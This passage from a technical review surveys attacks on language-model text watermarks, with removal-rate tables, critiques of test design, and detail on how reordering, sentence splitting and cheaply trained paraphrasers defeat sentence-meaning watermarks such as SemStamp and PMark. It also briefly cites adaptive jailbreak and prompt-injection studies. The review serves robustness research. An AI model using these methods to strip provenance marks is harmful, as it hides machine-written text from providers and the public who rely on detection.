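| SIRA | An open model to find and rewrite suspicious passages | 90% | 77% | 51% |
| Plain rewriting | Any capable language model | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Smoothing | The watermarked model's token probabilities and a compatible smaller model | 85% | 72% | 29% |
| DIPPER | A paraphrasing model | 82% | 69% | 59% |
| Random walk | The prompt, an editing model and a quality judge | 79% | 66% | 36% |

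Ranked only by how often they remove the watermark, SIRA is the strongest attack and smoothing is third. When the quality of the resulting text also counts, plain rewriting is first, SIRA third and smoothing last. For example, in the tests of SynthID-Text on Llama and Qwen, smoothing removed the watermark from 186 of the 191 texts that the detector had caught, but only 49 of the results passed the quality test. Plain rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of the results passed.

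Li and colleagues report two rates with different denominators. The removal rate covers only texts that the detector caught before the attack, while the joint rate covers all texts. The fourth column multiplies each removal rate by the share of texts caught beforehand, which separates the effect of the different denominators from the effect of lost quality. For plain rewriting, 13 of the 18 percentage points between the removal and joint rates come from texts that the detector had never caught. For SIRA, most of the difference comes from lost quality.

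Plain rewriting also led on web text when Li and colleagues required a grade of 2 or 4 instead of 3, but the size of its lead changed. On Llama and Qwen with the Unbiased Watermark, it beat the next attack by half a percentage point at a grade of 2 and by 16.5 points at a grade of 4. The order sometimes differs for individual models. On Qwen with SynthID-Text, SIRA led plain rewriting 87% to 85% at a grade of 3 but trailed it 76% to 78% at a grade of 4. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error, since each combination was tested on 100 texts.

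Li and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 1% but did not measure the rate on separate texts, so their removal rates have the calibration problem described above. They separately tested attackers who first learn about a particular scheme. One such attack produced forgeries that fooled the green-list detector 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% of the forgeries also passed the quality test.

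### Subject matter and missed originals

An attack can have a low joint success rate because the watermark is robust or because the detector misses the watermark even without an attack. On the general instructions, the detector for SIR caught almost none of the watermarked texts before any attack. Since there was almost nothing to remove, every attack had a joint success rate of zero, just as it would against a perfect watermark.

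SynthID-Text shows a milder version of this effect. The following results are for plain rewriting of 200 texts by Llama and Qwen:

| | Web text | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 192 | 113 |
| Watermark removed | 178 | 112 |
| Removed with quality kept | 170 | 104 |
| Joint success, share of all texts | 85% | 52% |
| Joint success, share of texts caught | 89% | 92% |

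The watermark looks much stronger on general instructions when the denominator is all texts, but slightly weaker when it is only the texts that the detector had caught. The first figure describes how often the attack turns a flagged text into a good unflagged one, but only the second measures robustness.

Reporting only the detection rate after an attack can make the attack look more damaging than it was. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a watermark called UPV at a false positive rate of 1%. UPV's detector caught 38% of texts after synonym replacement, but it had caught only 40% before, so the attack had almost no effect.

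Another test placed a watermarked passage inside human writing, with the passage making up 10% of the combined text. The green-list detector caught none of these texts. This failure matters to a provider who wants to find every machine-written paragraph. But an attacker who has to supply the other 90% has not removed the watermark in the usual sense, and many readers would consider the result human-written.

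Figures from different studies can also differ because the test conditions differ. When Liang and colleagues applied DIPPER to texts watermarked with Unigram, detection fell from 99.3% to 87.7%. Li and colleagues found that DIPPER removed the Unigram watermark from between 60% and 85% of the web texts that the detector had caught. Liang and colleagues used conclusions of academic papers, a larger model and a milder DIPPER setting, so the two results do not contradict each other.

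Prompt formatting can also affect an attack's measured success. Li and colleagues attacked green-list text from two versions of Qwen, one trained to follow instructions and one not. In one setting, when both versions used automatically selected prompt templates, plain rewriting had a joint success rate 17 percentage points higher on the instruction-trained version. Without the chat formatting, the difference was only 2 points.

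### Perplexity and similarity

All these success rates depend on how the researchers measured quality. The easiest measure to use is perplexity, which gives better scores to predictable text, whether or not it is well written. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that perplexity can favour repetitive text. Repetition can also raise the watermark score. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) suggests that repetition explains why, with a small green list, text quality seemed to improve slightly as the watermark became stronger. The model may have repeated phrases, which made the text more predictable and the watermark easier to detect.

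Perplexity can also exaggerate damage, particularly in short texts, where a single unusual word has a large effect. If an attack replaces a word with a probability of 1 in 10 with one whose probability is 1 in a million, and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by 78% in a 20-word text but only 6% in a 200-word text.

Perplexity does not measure whether an altered text keeps the meaning of the original. To measure that, researchers often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working software check that accepts a rewritten instruction if this score is at least 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a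 score of 0.96. The check accepted all 56 changes that altered the meaning. Those changes scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no threshold could cleanly separate the two groups.

Frias explains that similarity scores mostly reflect how much of the wording has changed. Reversing an instruction may take one word, while paraphrasing it faithfully may change nearly every word. His samples were small, and the best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both changed the same amount of wording. In a watermark test, a similarity threshold could reject a faithful paraphrase, making the watermark look stronger than it is, or accept an edit that reversed the meaning, making it look weaker.

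Similarity scores and judges can rank attacks differently. In tests by Li and colleagues on general instructions, with Qwen and the DIP watermark, embedding similarity averaged 0.85 for the smoothing attack and 0.78 for DIPPER. But scores from the judge Prometheus averaged 2.6 out of 5 for smoothing and 3.2 for DIPPER. Li and colleagues also included the prompt in the similarity scores when both compared texts began with it, and this identical opening makes any attack look more faithful.

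### Language models as judges

A language-model judge can follow an argument and detect a contradiction, but it has its own biases. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text they generated. On tasks requiring specialist knowledge, judges agreed with experts only about two-thirds of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) adds that well-known studies supporting the use of capable judges do not establish that smaller, locally run models are equally reliable.

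Researchers can reduce some of these biases. The dual-embeddings paper has its judge compare each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the two answers agree. Using a separate judge for the final grade also helps. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of machine translation, the model that had helped choose the translations scored them higher than a second judge did in all 12 conditions. An attack that uses a judge to choose among rewrites is likely to benefit in the same way if that judge also grades the results.

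Human evaluation also needs rules for comparing texts and counting ties. When Harel-Canada and colleagues built their benchmark of altered texts, annotators compared two versions without knowing which was the original, and a tie counted as preserved quality. If ties had counted as losses, the same answers would have given a lower rate of preserved quality.

Li and colleagues used no human raters, but they checked their 26,096 attacked texts for obvious failures. Using simple rules, they found 19 that were empty or contained only punctuation. They then inspected 251 suspicious texts with the help of Codex, an AI coding assistant, and found 235 unusable because they were repetitive, off the subject or missing essential content. Twenty of the unusable texts had counted as successful attacks with a grade of at least 3. Excluding them changed no average by more than 0.4 percentage points, and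 plain rewriting remained the strongest attack on all three sets of prompts. The other 25,826 texts were checked only with the simple rules, which could not detect a fluent paraphrase that had changed a fact.

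## Why standard attack tests overstate robustness

Most papers that propose a text watermark test it against a fixed set of edits. The researchers insert, delete or swap words, replace some with synonyms, and run the text through an off-the-shelf paraphraser. They rarely tailor these edits to the watermark, so one that survives them may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### The usual edits

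*AGMark* (2026) tests a watermark for models that take images as well as text against "five standard text-space attacks": random insertion, random deletion, synonyms, paraphrasing and translation. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by 11 percentage points to 0.886, and no other attack lowered it by as much as one point. The paper describes this as strong robustness to removal, but an AUROC of 0.886 can mean detecting only about 27% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

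*WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) generates several candidates for each stretch of text and keeps the one with the best balance of quality and watermark strength. Lin, Shao and colleagues tested it against insertions, synonym swaps and two paraphrasers, Pegasus from 2020 and Parrot from 2021. After paraphrasing with Parrot, their detector caught about 10 percentage points more texts than the green-list scheme did. They call the method robust to paraphrasing, but their tests support only the claim that it survives two old paraphrasers better than the watermarks it builds on. Asking a current language model to rewrite the text is a much stronger attack.

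*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) hides an identifying number in short texts such as product reviews. The attacker in its tests may change 10% of the tokens, which is 20 tokens in a 200-token text. The attacker can delete words, insert random dictionary words, swap in synonyms, or have a language model rewrite one continuous stretch, but cannot rewrite the whole text. After random insertions, the detector still recovered the full number from nearly 60% of texts.

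Capping edits at 10% of tokens almost guarantees that plain detection will succeed. Even with a four-token window, a text that starts at z = 10 still scores about 5.9 after an editor replaces a random tenth of its tokens. The test in *Look It Up* is more demanding than this calculation suggests, because recovering a whole number is harder than detecting a watermark, but it still supports only a claim about light editing.

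### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in the nineteenth century. A provider can replace a leaked key in minutes but would have to build a new system if the design leaked. Watermark designs are often already public. Google, for example, has published the design of SynthID-Text.

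Knowing a watermark's design helps an attacker even without the key, because they can run a private copy with their own keys and test which ways of rewriting remove the pattern. They can't test this on the provider's text without access to the provider's detector.

A tester who knows a detector's design can also try attacks that aren't on any standard list. The detector in *Look It Up* reads only the first 127 or 200 tokens of a text, so the tester would try adding a new opening paragraph, which might push most of the watermarked text out of range. The provider could respond by searching from several starting points, but this would produce more false positives. Janas and colleagues scattered their insertions at random within the 10% cap, so they didn't test this attack.

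Some recent papers distinguish attackers by whether they use the watermark's design. *PURA* (2026) describes a non-adaptive attacker, who makes generic edits, and an adaptive attacker, who tailors the attack to the published method. The adaptive attacker may use open language models, public collections of watermarked text and private copies of the watermark. Neither attacker has the key or learns whether an attempt succeeded.

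### Lessons from image classifiers

Research on adversarial examples shows how misleading fixed tests can be. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misjudge it. The usual way to find one is to follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them made the gradient useless to standard attacks, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The attacks failed, so the defences looked robust. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations and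 averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

The original tests had failed to find adversarial examples that already existed. One of the other two defences, which trains the network on adversarial examples, held up better. It still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and the attack results did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. Existing attacks were tuned to existing defences, so they may work poorly against a new one even when a small correction would fix them.

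By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, but these tests often still overstated robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen published defences, most of which had such tests, and broke all of them at least partly. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own analysis.

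The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed all 12, although such defences can look robust against fixed attacks.

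This history doesn't prove that every watermark will fail. Attackers of image classifiers could inspect the whole defence, whereas a watermark has a secret key. Some guarantees, such as Unigram's bound on the number of edits, also hold against every attacker who stays within the guarantee's limits. But where no proof applies, how robust a watermark seems depends on how hard people have tried to break it.

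### An experiment with trained paraphrasers

In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) call a watermark (ε, δ)-robust if, for any paraphrasing method, the probability that the paraphrased text both escapes detection and has a quality above δ is less than ε. To test this systematically, they turned the definition into a training objective in which the paraphraser maximises the sum of the detector's p-value for the rewritten text and a score for the text's quality, averaged over many random keys and prompts.

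Their attacker knows the watermarking method but not the provider's key. The attacker trains a paraphraser on text from a small open model, using its own copy of the watermark. It has no access to the provider's model or detector and collects none of the provider's watermarked text for training. Preparing the data and training the paraphraser took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost less than $10.

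The main experiments tested four watermarks: green lists, Aaronson's scheme, the undetectable watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, and a distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. The prompts asked for book reports, stories and fake news, and the detector flagged texts with a p-value below 0.01. When the provider used Llama-2-13B and the attacker used Llama-2-7B, paraphrasers trained against the watermark being tested removed it from at least 96.6% of texts, and those trained against a different watermark still succeeded on at least 94.3%.

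The following results are for Aaronson's watermark on text from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than any of the attackers' open models:

| Attack | Watermark removed |
|---|---|
| Contractions, word swaps or synonyms | Under 20% |
| Llama-2-7B without special training | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Llama-2-7B trained against other watermarks | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained against this watermark | 97.3% |

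Testing only synonym substitution would have made this watermark look robust. Most of the increase in the attack's success comes from using a language model, and training the model adds a further gain. Knowing which watermark the provider uses helps an attacker little, since training against a different one worked almost as well. Diaa and colleagues suggest that this is because all four schemes work on tokens, so the same kinds of rewording disrupt them all. In further tests, trained paraphrasers also worked against SynthID-Text, Unigram and SIR. A provider therefore can't rely on keeping its choice of scheme secret to prevent these attacks.

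The removal was not quite complete. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unwatermarked text, the detector still caught 20% of attacked green-list texts and 23% of attacked texts with Aaronson's watermark, roughly twice as many as it would flag by chance.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The main measure was Llama-3-8B's grade of how well each text answered the prompt. On Llama-3.1-70B's text, the trained paraphrasers in the table scored about 0.85 out of 1, slightly above GPT-3.5's 0.84. But Diaa and colleagues report average quality separately from the removal rate, and a paraphrase can answer the prompt well while leaving out much of the original text.

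One of their examples is an essay on *Don Quixote*. The original had 463 green tokens out of 504. Ordinary paraphrasing by Llama-2-7B left 301 out of 502, and the trained paraphraser left 201 out of 441. With half the vocabulary green, the z-scores are about 18.8, 4.5 and −1.9, so only the trained paraphraser's version would have fallen below a detection threshold of 4. But that version also left out the windmills Quixote mistakes for giants and the puppet play he takes for real. The ordinary paraphrase kept both.

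### How much meaning the attack may change

*RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; later accepted at ICML 2026) defines a watermark's adaptive robustness radius as the smallest change in meaning with which some paraphraser and prompt from an allowed set can evade the detector. Calculating this radius exactly is infeasible. A successful attack shows only that the radius is no larger than the change it made, and a failed attack doesn't show that the radius is large.

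In one set of experiments, GPT-4o removed the Unigram watermark from only 6.75% of 1,500-token texts. A 3-billion-parameter model trained for the attack removed it from 98.5%. Testing only GPT-4o would have made Unigram look very robust at that length.

But the result of such a comparison depends on how much of the content must survive. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested the same attack on watermarks that a model is prompted to add. On one of them, the attack succeeded on 98% of texts under the loosest condition for preserving content, 26% under a stricter one and 1% under the strictest. Ordinary rewriting by a language model succeeded on 54% to 55% under all three conditions. The attack was designed for other kinds of watermark, so a purpose-built attack might still succeed under the strictest condition. The drop from 98% to 1% shows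 why adaptive tests need to score watermark removal and text quality together on the same texts.

### What a common test changed

When each paper chooses its own attacks, nobody can compare the results. Liang and colleagues built a testing platform called WaterPark to run many watermarks through the same attacks. The following detection rates are for conclusions of academic papers written by Qwen2.5-14B, at a false positive rate of 1%:

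| Watermark | No attack | Typing errors | Synonyms | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists with a window | 99.3% | 22.2% | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 87.7% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 99.6% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 56.0% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 73.8% |

The last three schemes hold up about equally well against synonym replacement but differ clearly against the paraphraser DIPPER. Unigram does best, probably because its fixed list doesn't depend on neighbouring words. An earlier benchmark had rated Unigram fragile because of this same design choice. The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues ties its pattern to the position in the text instead of the preceding words, and its detector allows for some insertions and deletions. In the WaterPark tests, this design did help against word edits, but it lost much of its advantage when the length of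 the text changed.

Later tests also did not support two other robustness claims. UPV's developers had reported that it survived rewriting better than green lists, but Liang and colleagues found that detection was poor for both after GPT models rewrote the text. They also found that neither UPV's neural detector nor a simpler one that adds up token scores withstood heavy paraphrasing, and that the simpler one did slightly better against misspellings and synonyms. The Unbiased Watermark was supposed to resist word substitution better than green lists, but in the common test the two were about equal on synonyms, and the Unbiased Watermark was more vulnerable to paraphrasing.

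Robustness also depends on how a scheme selects tokens. In the test with a short watermarked passage hidden in human writing, Aaronson's detector caught 86% of texts, while the green-list detector caught none. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger signal that Aaronson's rule leaves in each token. However, they used default settings throughout, and a larger bias towards green tokens would also strengthen the green-list signal, so part of the difference may come from the settings rather than the design.

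The rankings are also a poor guide to robustness against stronger attackers. After ChatGPT, a more capable paraphraser than DIPPER, rewrote texts that the detectors had caught, every detector caught fewer than 30% of them. A few more rounds of paraphrasing brought detection rates below 15% even for Aaronson's scheme and for Unigram, the most robust scheme in the table against DIPPER.

WaterPark also includes an adaptive attack in which the attacker trains a classifier to recognise watermarked text, edits a text until it fools the classifier, and then tests it on the real detector. The detection rate for most watermarks fell below 10%. But the classifier was trained on watermarked text from OPT-1.3B and unwatermarked text from ChatGPT, so it may have learned to distinguish the two models' styles. The edits were also heavier than DIPPER's. The attack may therefore have worked mainly because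 it changed so many words, rather than because the classifier had learned anything about the watermark.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Researchers have reasons for leaving out the strongest attacks. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker makes edits that take little effort or uses a weaker model than the provider's, because anyone with a better model could generate unwatermarked text directly. Janas and colleagues exclude heavy rewriting for similar reasons and add that they are concerned with short text produced in bulk. This argument is good for product reviews, since a small open model can write a convincing review without the provider's help.

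This argument is weaker for difficult texts, which a small model may be able to reword but not write. In the experiment by Diaa and colleagues, models with at most 7 billion parameters removed a watermark from the output of a model with 70 billion.

Most people who use a chatbot will never train a paraphraser. They shorten an answer, correct a few sentences or paste a paragraph into an email. A provider who wants to know how often its watermark survives such use should test ordinary edits, preferably ones that real users made. A test against a trained attacker would greatly underestimate that rate.

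The two kinds of test can give very different figures for the same watermark. Suppose the detector catches 95% of texts from the 90% of users who edit lightly, 30% from the 9% who paraphrase with a chatbot, and 3% from the 1% who use a trained paraphraser. Overall, it catches 88% of texts. That figure helps estimate how much AI text circulates on a website, but if the 1% are running a propaganda campaign, the relevant figure for detecting it is 3%.

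The share of users with a strong attack can also grow quickly, because running a trained paraphraser takes much less expertise than training one. Diaa and colleagues released theirs to help other researchers test watermarks. Once such a tool is easy to use, an attacker doesn't have to know anything about watermarking.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes the attacker that a watermark is supposed to withstand. Recent papers make very different choices:

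| Source | What the attacker knows and has | Limits on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Janas and colleagues | The watermarked text; generic edits | 10% of tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | Samples of watermarked and ordinary text, but no copy of the watermarking procedure | Cheap edits or a weaker model |
| *PURA*, adaptive attacker | The design, public watermarked texts and private copies of the watermark | No feedback from the detector |
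| Diaa and colleagues | The design and private copies of the watermark | Open models with up to 7 billion parameters; under $10 |
| *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, main attacker | The design and the text to be attacked | A weaker model and a fixed budget of effort |

An adequate threat model specifies whether the attacker knows the watermark's design, how much watermarked text they can collect, which models they can run, and their budget in money, computing time or attempts. It also specifies what access they have to the detector, since an attacker who can check each attempt has a large advantage over one who must guess. If the claim covers both forgery and removal, each needs its own test.

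How a test defines a successful attack matters as much as how it describes the attacker. The definition has to include the detector's false positive rate, the length and type of text, and how good the text must still be after the attack to serve the attacker's purpose.

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* reports attack success rates at several levels of effort and required text quality. Its adaptive attack succeeded more often than ordinary paraphrasers against watermarks placed in sentence meaning. The paper notes that each rate describes one attack at one level of effort. A different attack, or the same one with more attempts, could do better.

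*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* reports that its watermark resisted an attack that tries to forge text by learning from 2,000 watermarked samples, but says this result should not be read as "comprehensive adaptive robustness".

A claim about removal could be just as specific, for example: "On 500-word essays, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best of six attacks removed the watermark and kept all the main points in 12% of texts. The attackers knew the design but not the key, had no access to the detector, and spent up to $10 on training." Another researcher could check that claim or improve on the result with a seventh attack.

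## Watermarks placed in sentence meaning

Paraphrasing changes most of a text's tokens but little of its meaning. Several watermarks therefore put the pattern in the meaning of whole sentences rather than in individual words. In tests that reworded one sentence at a time, the best of them survived far better than green lists. In August 2026, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum showed in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* that an attacker who rewrites the whole text can still remove these watermarks from a third to a half of documents while keeping most of the content.

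### SemStamp

In *SemStamp*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use an encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding. They trained it on sets of three sentences (an original, its paraphrase and an unrelated sentence) until it placed the original clearly closer to the paraphrase than to the unrelated one.

Three random planes through the origin divide the space of vectors into 2³ = 8 regions. The planes and the encoder are the secret key. Before each new sentence, the software randomly chooses two valid regions, using the previous sentence's region as the seed. The model then writes candidate sentences until one has a vector in a valid region. The software also rejects sentences whose vectors lie very close to a plane, because a small change in wording could move them across it. After a set number of failures, it keeps the last candidate.

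The detector splits a text into sentences, encodes them and counts how many fall in valid regions. In a human text with 12 scored sentences, about 3 should fall in valid regions by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If all 12 do, z = 6. Requiring at least 8 keeps the false positive rate below 1% if the sentences are independent. To evade detection when all 12 start in valid regions, an attacker has to push five of them out.

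Because the candidates usually differ in meaning, the watermark partly determines what the text says. In one example, the prompt places a character named Richard at a law firm. Without a watermark, he goes to an inn, where he meets a woman named Hannah. With SemStamp, he meets Lydgate and discusses a trial. A story can continue in many ways, but a question with one correct answer leaves few acceptable alternatives to sample.

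SemStamp's detector caught 33.9% of news texts after GPT-3.5 had reworded them one sentence at a time, compared with 17.4% for green lists, at a false positive rate of 1%. With the paraphraser Pegasus, SemStamp caught 83.7% and green lists 82.1%. But when Hou and colleagues selected the Pegasus paraphrases that shared the fewest word pairs with the original, green-list detection fell to 42.7% and SemStamp's only to 76.7%. SemStamp's text was almost as predictable as unwatermarked text, with a perplexity of 10.2 instead of 10.0, but generation was about 21 times slower. Hou and colleagues also acknowledged that the scheme does not withstand paraphrasers that reorder sentences.

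### Clusters, medians and a single pattern

Random planes can separate sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the planes with eight clusters fitted to sentences from one kind of writing, such as news, so that the boundaries tend to run between topics. This raised detection on news reworded by GPT-3.5 to 55.5%, and cut the candidates needed per sentence on book summaries from 20.9 to 13.3. The clusters have to suit the text, though. On book summaries reworded by the paraphraser Parrot, detection was 86.3% with clusters and an encoder fitted to book summaries but 65.5% with those fitted to news.

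*PMark* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets four tests from each sentence instead of one, so twelve sentences give 48 tests. For each sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the software measures how closely each one's vector aligns with a secret vector. It splits the candidates at the median, and a random bit from the key determines whether the upper or lower 32 remain. Repeating the split with three more secret vectors leaves 16, then 8, then 4 candidates, and the software picks one of the four at random. Averaged over the key's bits, every candidate has the same chance of selection, so the method is distortion-free. The detector has to estimate the medians again, which requires running the language model. In tests with several paraphrasers that reworded the text one sentence at a time, the detector still caught at least 93% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

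PMark's key has separate bits for each position in the text, so the detector tests a moved sentence against the wrong bits. *SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws one random pattern for each response, and every sentence has to match it. The detector doesn't know the pattern and infers it from the side of each boundary that most sentences fall on. The paper tests this by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite whole passages by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and avoid the original wording. On prompts from BookSum, a collection of book texts, SAMark's detector caught 88.1% of the rewritten passages at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 57.5% for PMark, 43.1% for k-SemStamp, 39.8% for SemStamp and 10.4% for SynthID-Text.

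This inference can cause the detector to flag human writing. A human article on one topic may also have most of its sentences on one side of a boundary, and the detector treats that side as the pattern. The threshold therefore has to be high, so the detector misses more watermarked text.

### How far a faithful rewrite moves a sentence

All four schemes assume that a faithful rewrite moves a sentence's vector too little to take it out of its region. Nobody has proved this for real paraphrases, and the margins are small. SemStamp requires a cosine of at least 0.02 between the sentence's vector and the direction perpendicular to each plane. This guarantees that a rewrite stays in the same region only when its similarity to the original is at least 0.9998. In Frias's tests, which used another encoder, faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

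The assumption often works anyway because the space has many dimensions. If a rewrite with a similarity of 0.95 moved the vector in a random direction, a sentence at the margin would cross a given plane only about 5% of the time, since almost all the movement would be parallel to the plane. But an attacker who can choose among many rewrites can look for one that crosses it.

PMark proves a bound on the chance that rewriting a sentence destroys one piece of watermark evidence, but the bound guarantees little for ordinary paraphrases. If the rewritten sentence's similarity to the original is at least 1 − d, this chance is at most the share of possible sentences whose alignment with the secret vector lies within √(2d) of the median. In practice, nearly all sentences have an alignment between −0.08 and 0.08, with the median near zero. Once similarity falls below about 0.997, nearly all sentences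 lie within √(2d) of the median, and the bound is close to 100%.

Reordering sentences can defeat SemStamp and k-SemStamp without changing any sentence's vector, because both use the previous sentence to choose the valid regions. If an editor gives every sentence a new predecessor from a different region than the old one, the valid regions are chosen again at random, and each sentence lands in one about a quarter of the time. In the example with 12 valid sentences, the expected number of valid sentences falls to three and z falls from 6 to zero. For PMark, a moved sentence matches each bit half the time, which is also chance level.

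Splitting a sentence disturbs three of SemStamp's tests. Both fragments get new vectors, and the sentence after them takes its valid regions from a fragment instead of the original sentence. Merging two sentences can disturb two tests. Such changes are common in ordinary paraphrasing. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 500 texts, and most ended up with a different number of sentences. At a false positive rate of 5%, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91% to 22%. It was 52.9% in the original SemStamp tests, where GPT-3.5 had to rewrite one sentence at a time.

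AliMark's watermark uses a fixed secret sequence of bits, and its detector tries to undo sentence splits and merges. The detector joins each pair of neighbouring sentences and cuts each sentence in half, one change at a time, then keeps the version that best fits the sequence. A 12-sentence text has 24 versions, including the original, and the detection threshold has to allow for this search.

### The August 2026 study

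Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum designed an attack around all three weaknesses. Their attacker knows only the published design and one watermarked text. The attacker runs a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser, smaller than the provider's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a public encoder different from the provider's. The attack assumes that rewrites which move a sentence far in the public encoder's space also tend to move it far in the provider's, which held when they checked it for SemStamp and PMark. Like an adversarial example, the attack exploits changes that affect a neural network more than a reader.

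They tested it on 1,024 continuations of news articles for each watermark. A success required both that the detector missed the rewritten text and that a language-model judge gave it at least 90% for keeping the original's content. The table shows the share of texts on which each attack succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Watermark | Caught before any attack | Rewording one sentence at a time | DIPPER | New attack |
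|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 93.1% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 97.1% | 5.2% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| PMark | 97.2% | 2.8% | 26.9% | 46.1% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 32.6% |

The earlier claims were accurate for the attacks tested. PMark is the strongest of the four when an attacker rewords one sentence at a time, and that attack succeeds only 2.8% of the time. But readers could not have predicted the 46.1% from that result.

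For k-SemStamp, rewriting the text as a whole accounted for most of the correction. DIPPER succeeded on 30.3% of texts, and the purpose-built attack added only three percentage points. PMark and SAMark resisted DIPPER better, so testing them with DIPPER alone would have missed much of their weakness.

The attack success rates include texts that the detector had already missed before the attack. For SAMark, these could account for up to 13.8 of the 32.6 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught only 45.7% of texts before any attack, because single-topic human articles had raised the threshold. For PMark and k-SemStamp, texts already missed could account for at most three points.

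The judge rated each rewrite's content from 0 to 5 on whether it kept the claims, got the details right, avoided additions and avoided contradictions. An otherwise perfect rewrite could therefore contradict the original in a few places and still score 90%.

### The redesign

Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum then changed SemStamp and k-SemStamp to address each weakness, and called the results SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp. To resist rewording, the software draws 64 candidates and keeps the one whose vector lies deepest inside a valid region, instead of the first that qualifies. To resist reordering, it uses the same valid regions throughout the text, just as Unigram uses a single green list. To resist splitting and merging, it watermarks stretches of at most 15 words, chosen by a public rule that cuts the text where the meaning changes most.

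Fixed regions encourage the model to repeat itself, so the software also prefers candidates from a different valid region than the one before. The researchers adapted their attack to the design at every stage. For k-SemStamp, the changes had these cumulative effects:

| Design | Attack success | Writing quality | Candidates per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SemStamp | 33.3% | 80.6% | 4.9 |
| Deepest of 64 candidates | 20.0% | 75.2% | 64 |
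| Same valid regions throughout | 12.1% | 76.0% | 64 |
| Preference for a new region | 22.6% | 78.7% | 64 |
| Shorter units (k-SwordStamp) | 10.8% | 76.2% | 107.4 |

The final design cuts the attack's success rate by two-thirds, while detection of unaltered text stays at 97%. Quality falls by 4.4 percentage points, from a level already below the judge's 84.9% for unwatermarked text. The largest loss is in how informative the text is. SwordStamp loses less quality (1.8 points), but the attack still succeeds on 18.7% of its texts. Quality and robustness can conflict directly, as the preference for a new region recovered 2.7 points of quality but nearly doubled the attack's success rate.

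k-SwordStamp draws about 22 times as many candidates per sentence as k-SemStamp. The software can generate each set of 64 in parallel, but the provider still has to pay for the extra computation.

Fixed regions bring back a weakness of Unigram, because someone who collects enough watermarked text could try to learn which ones are valid. Two valid regions out of eight allow only 28 possible choices, though an attacker would also need to approximate the provider's private encoder and regions. The study excludes attackers who collect many texts, so the 10.8% figure doesn't include this risk.

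### An attacker who has the key

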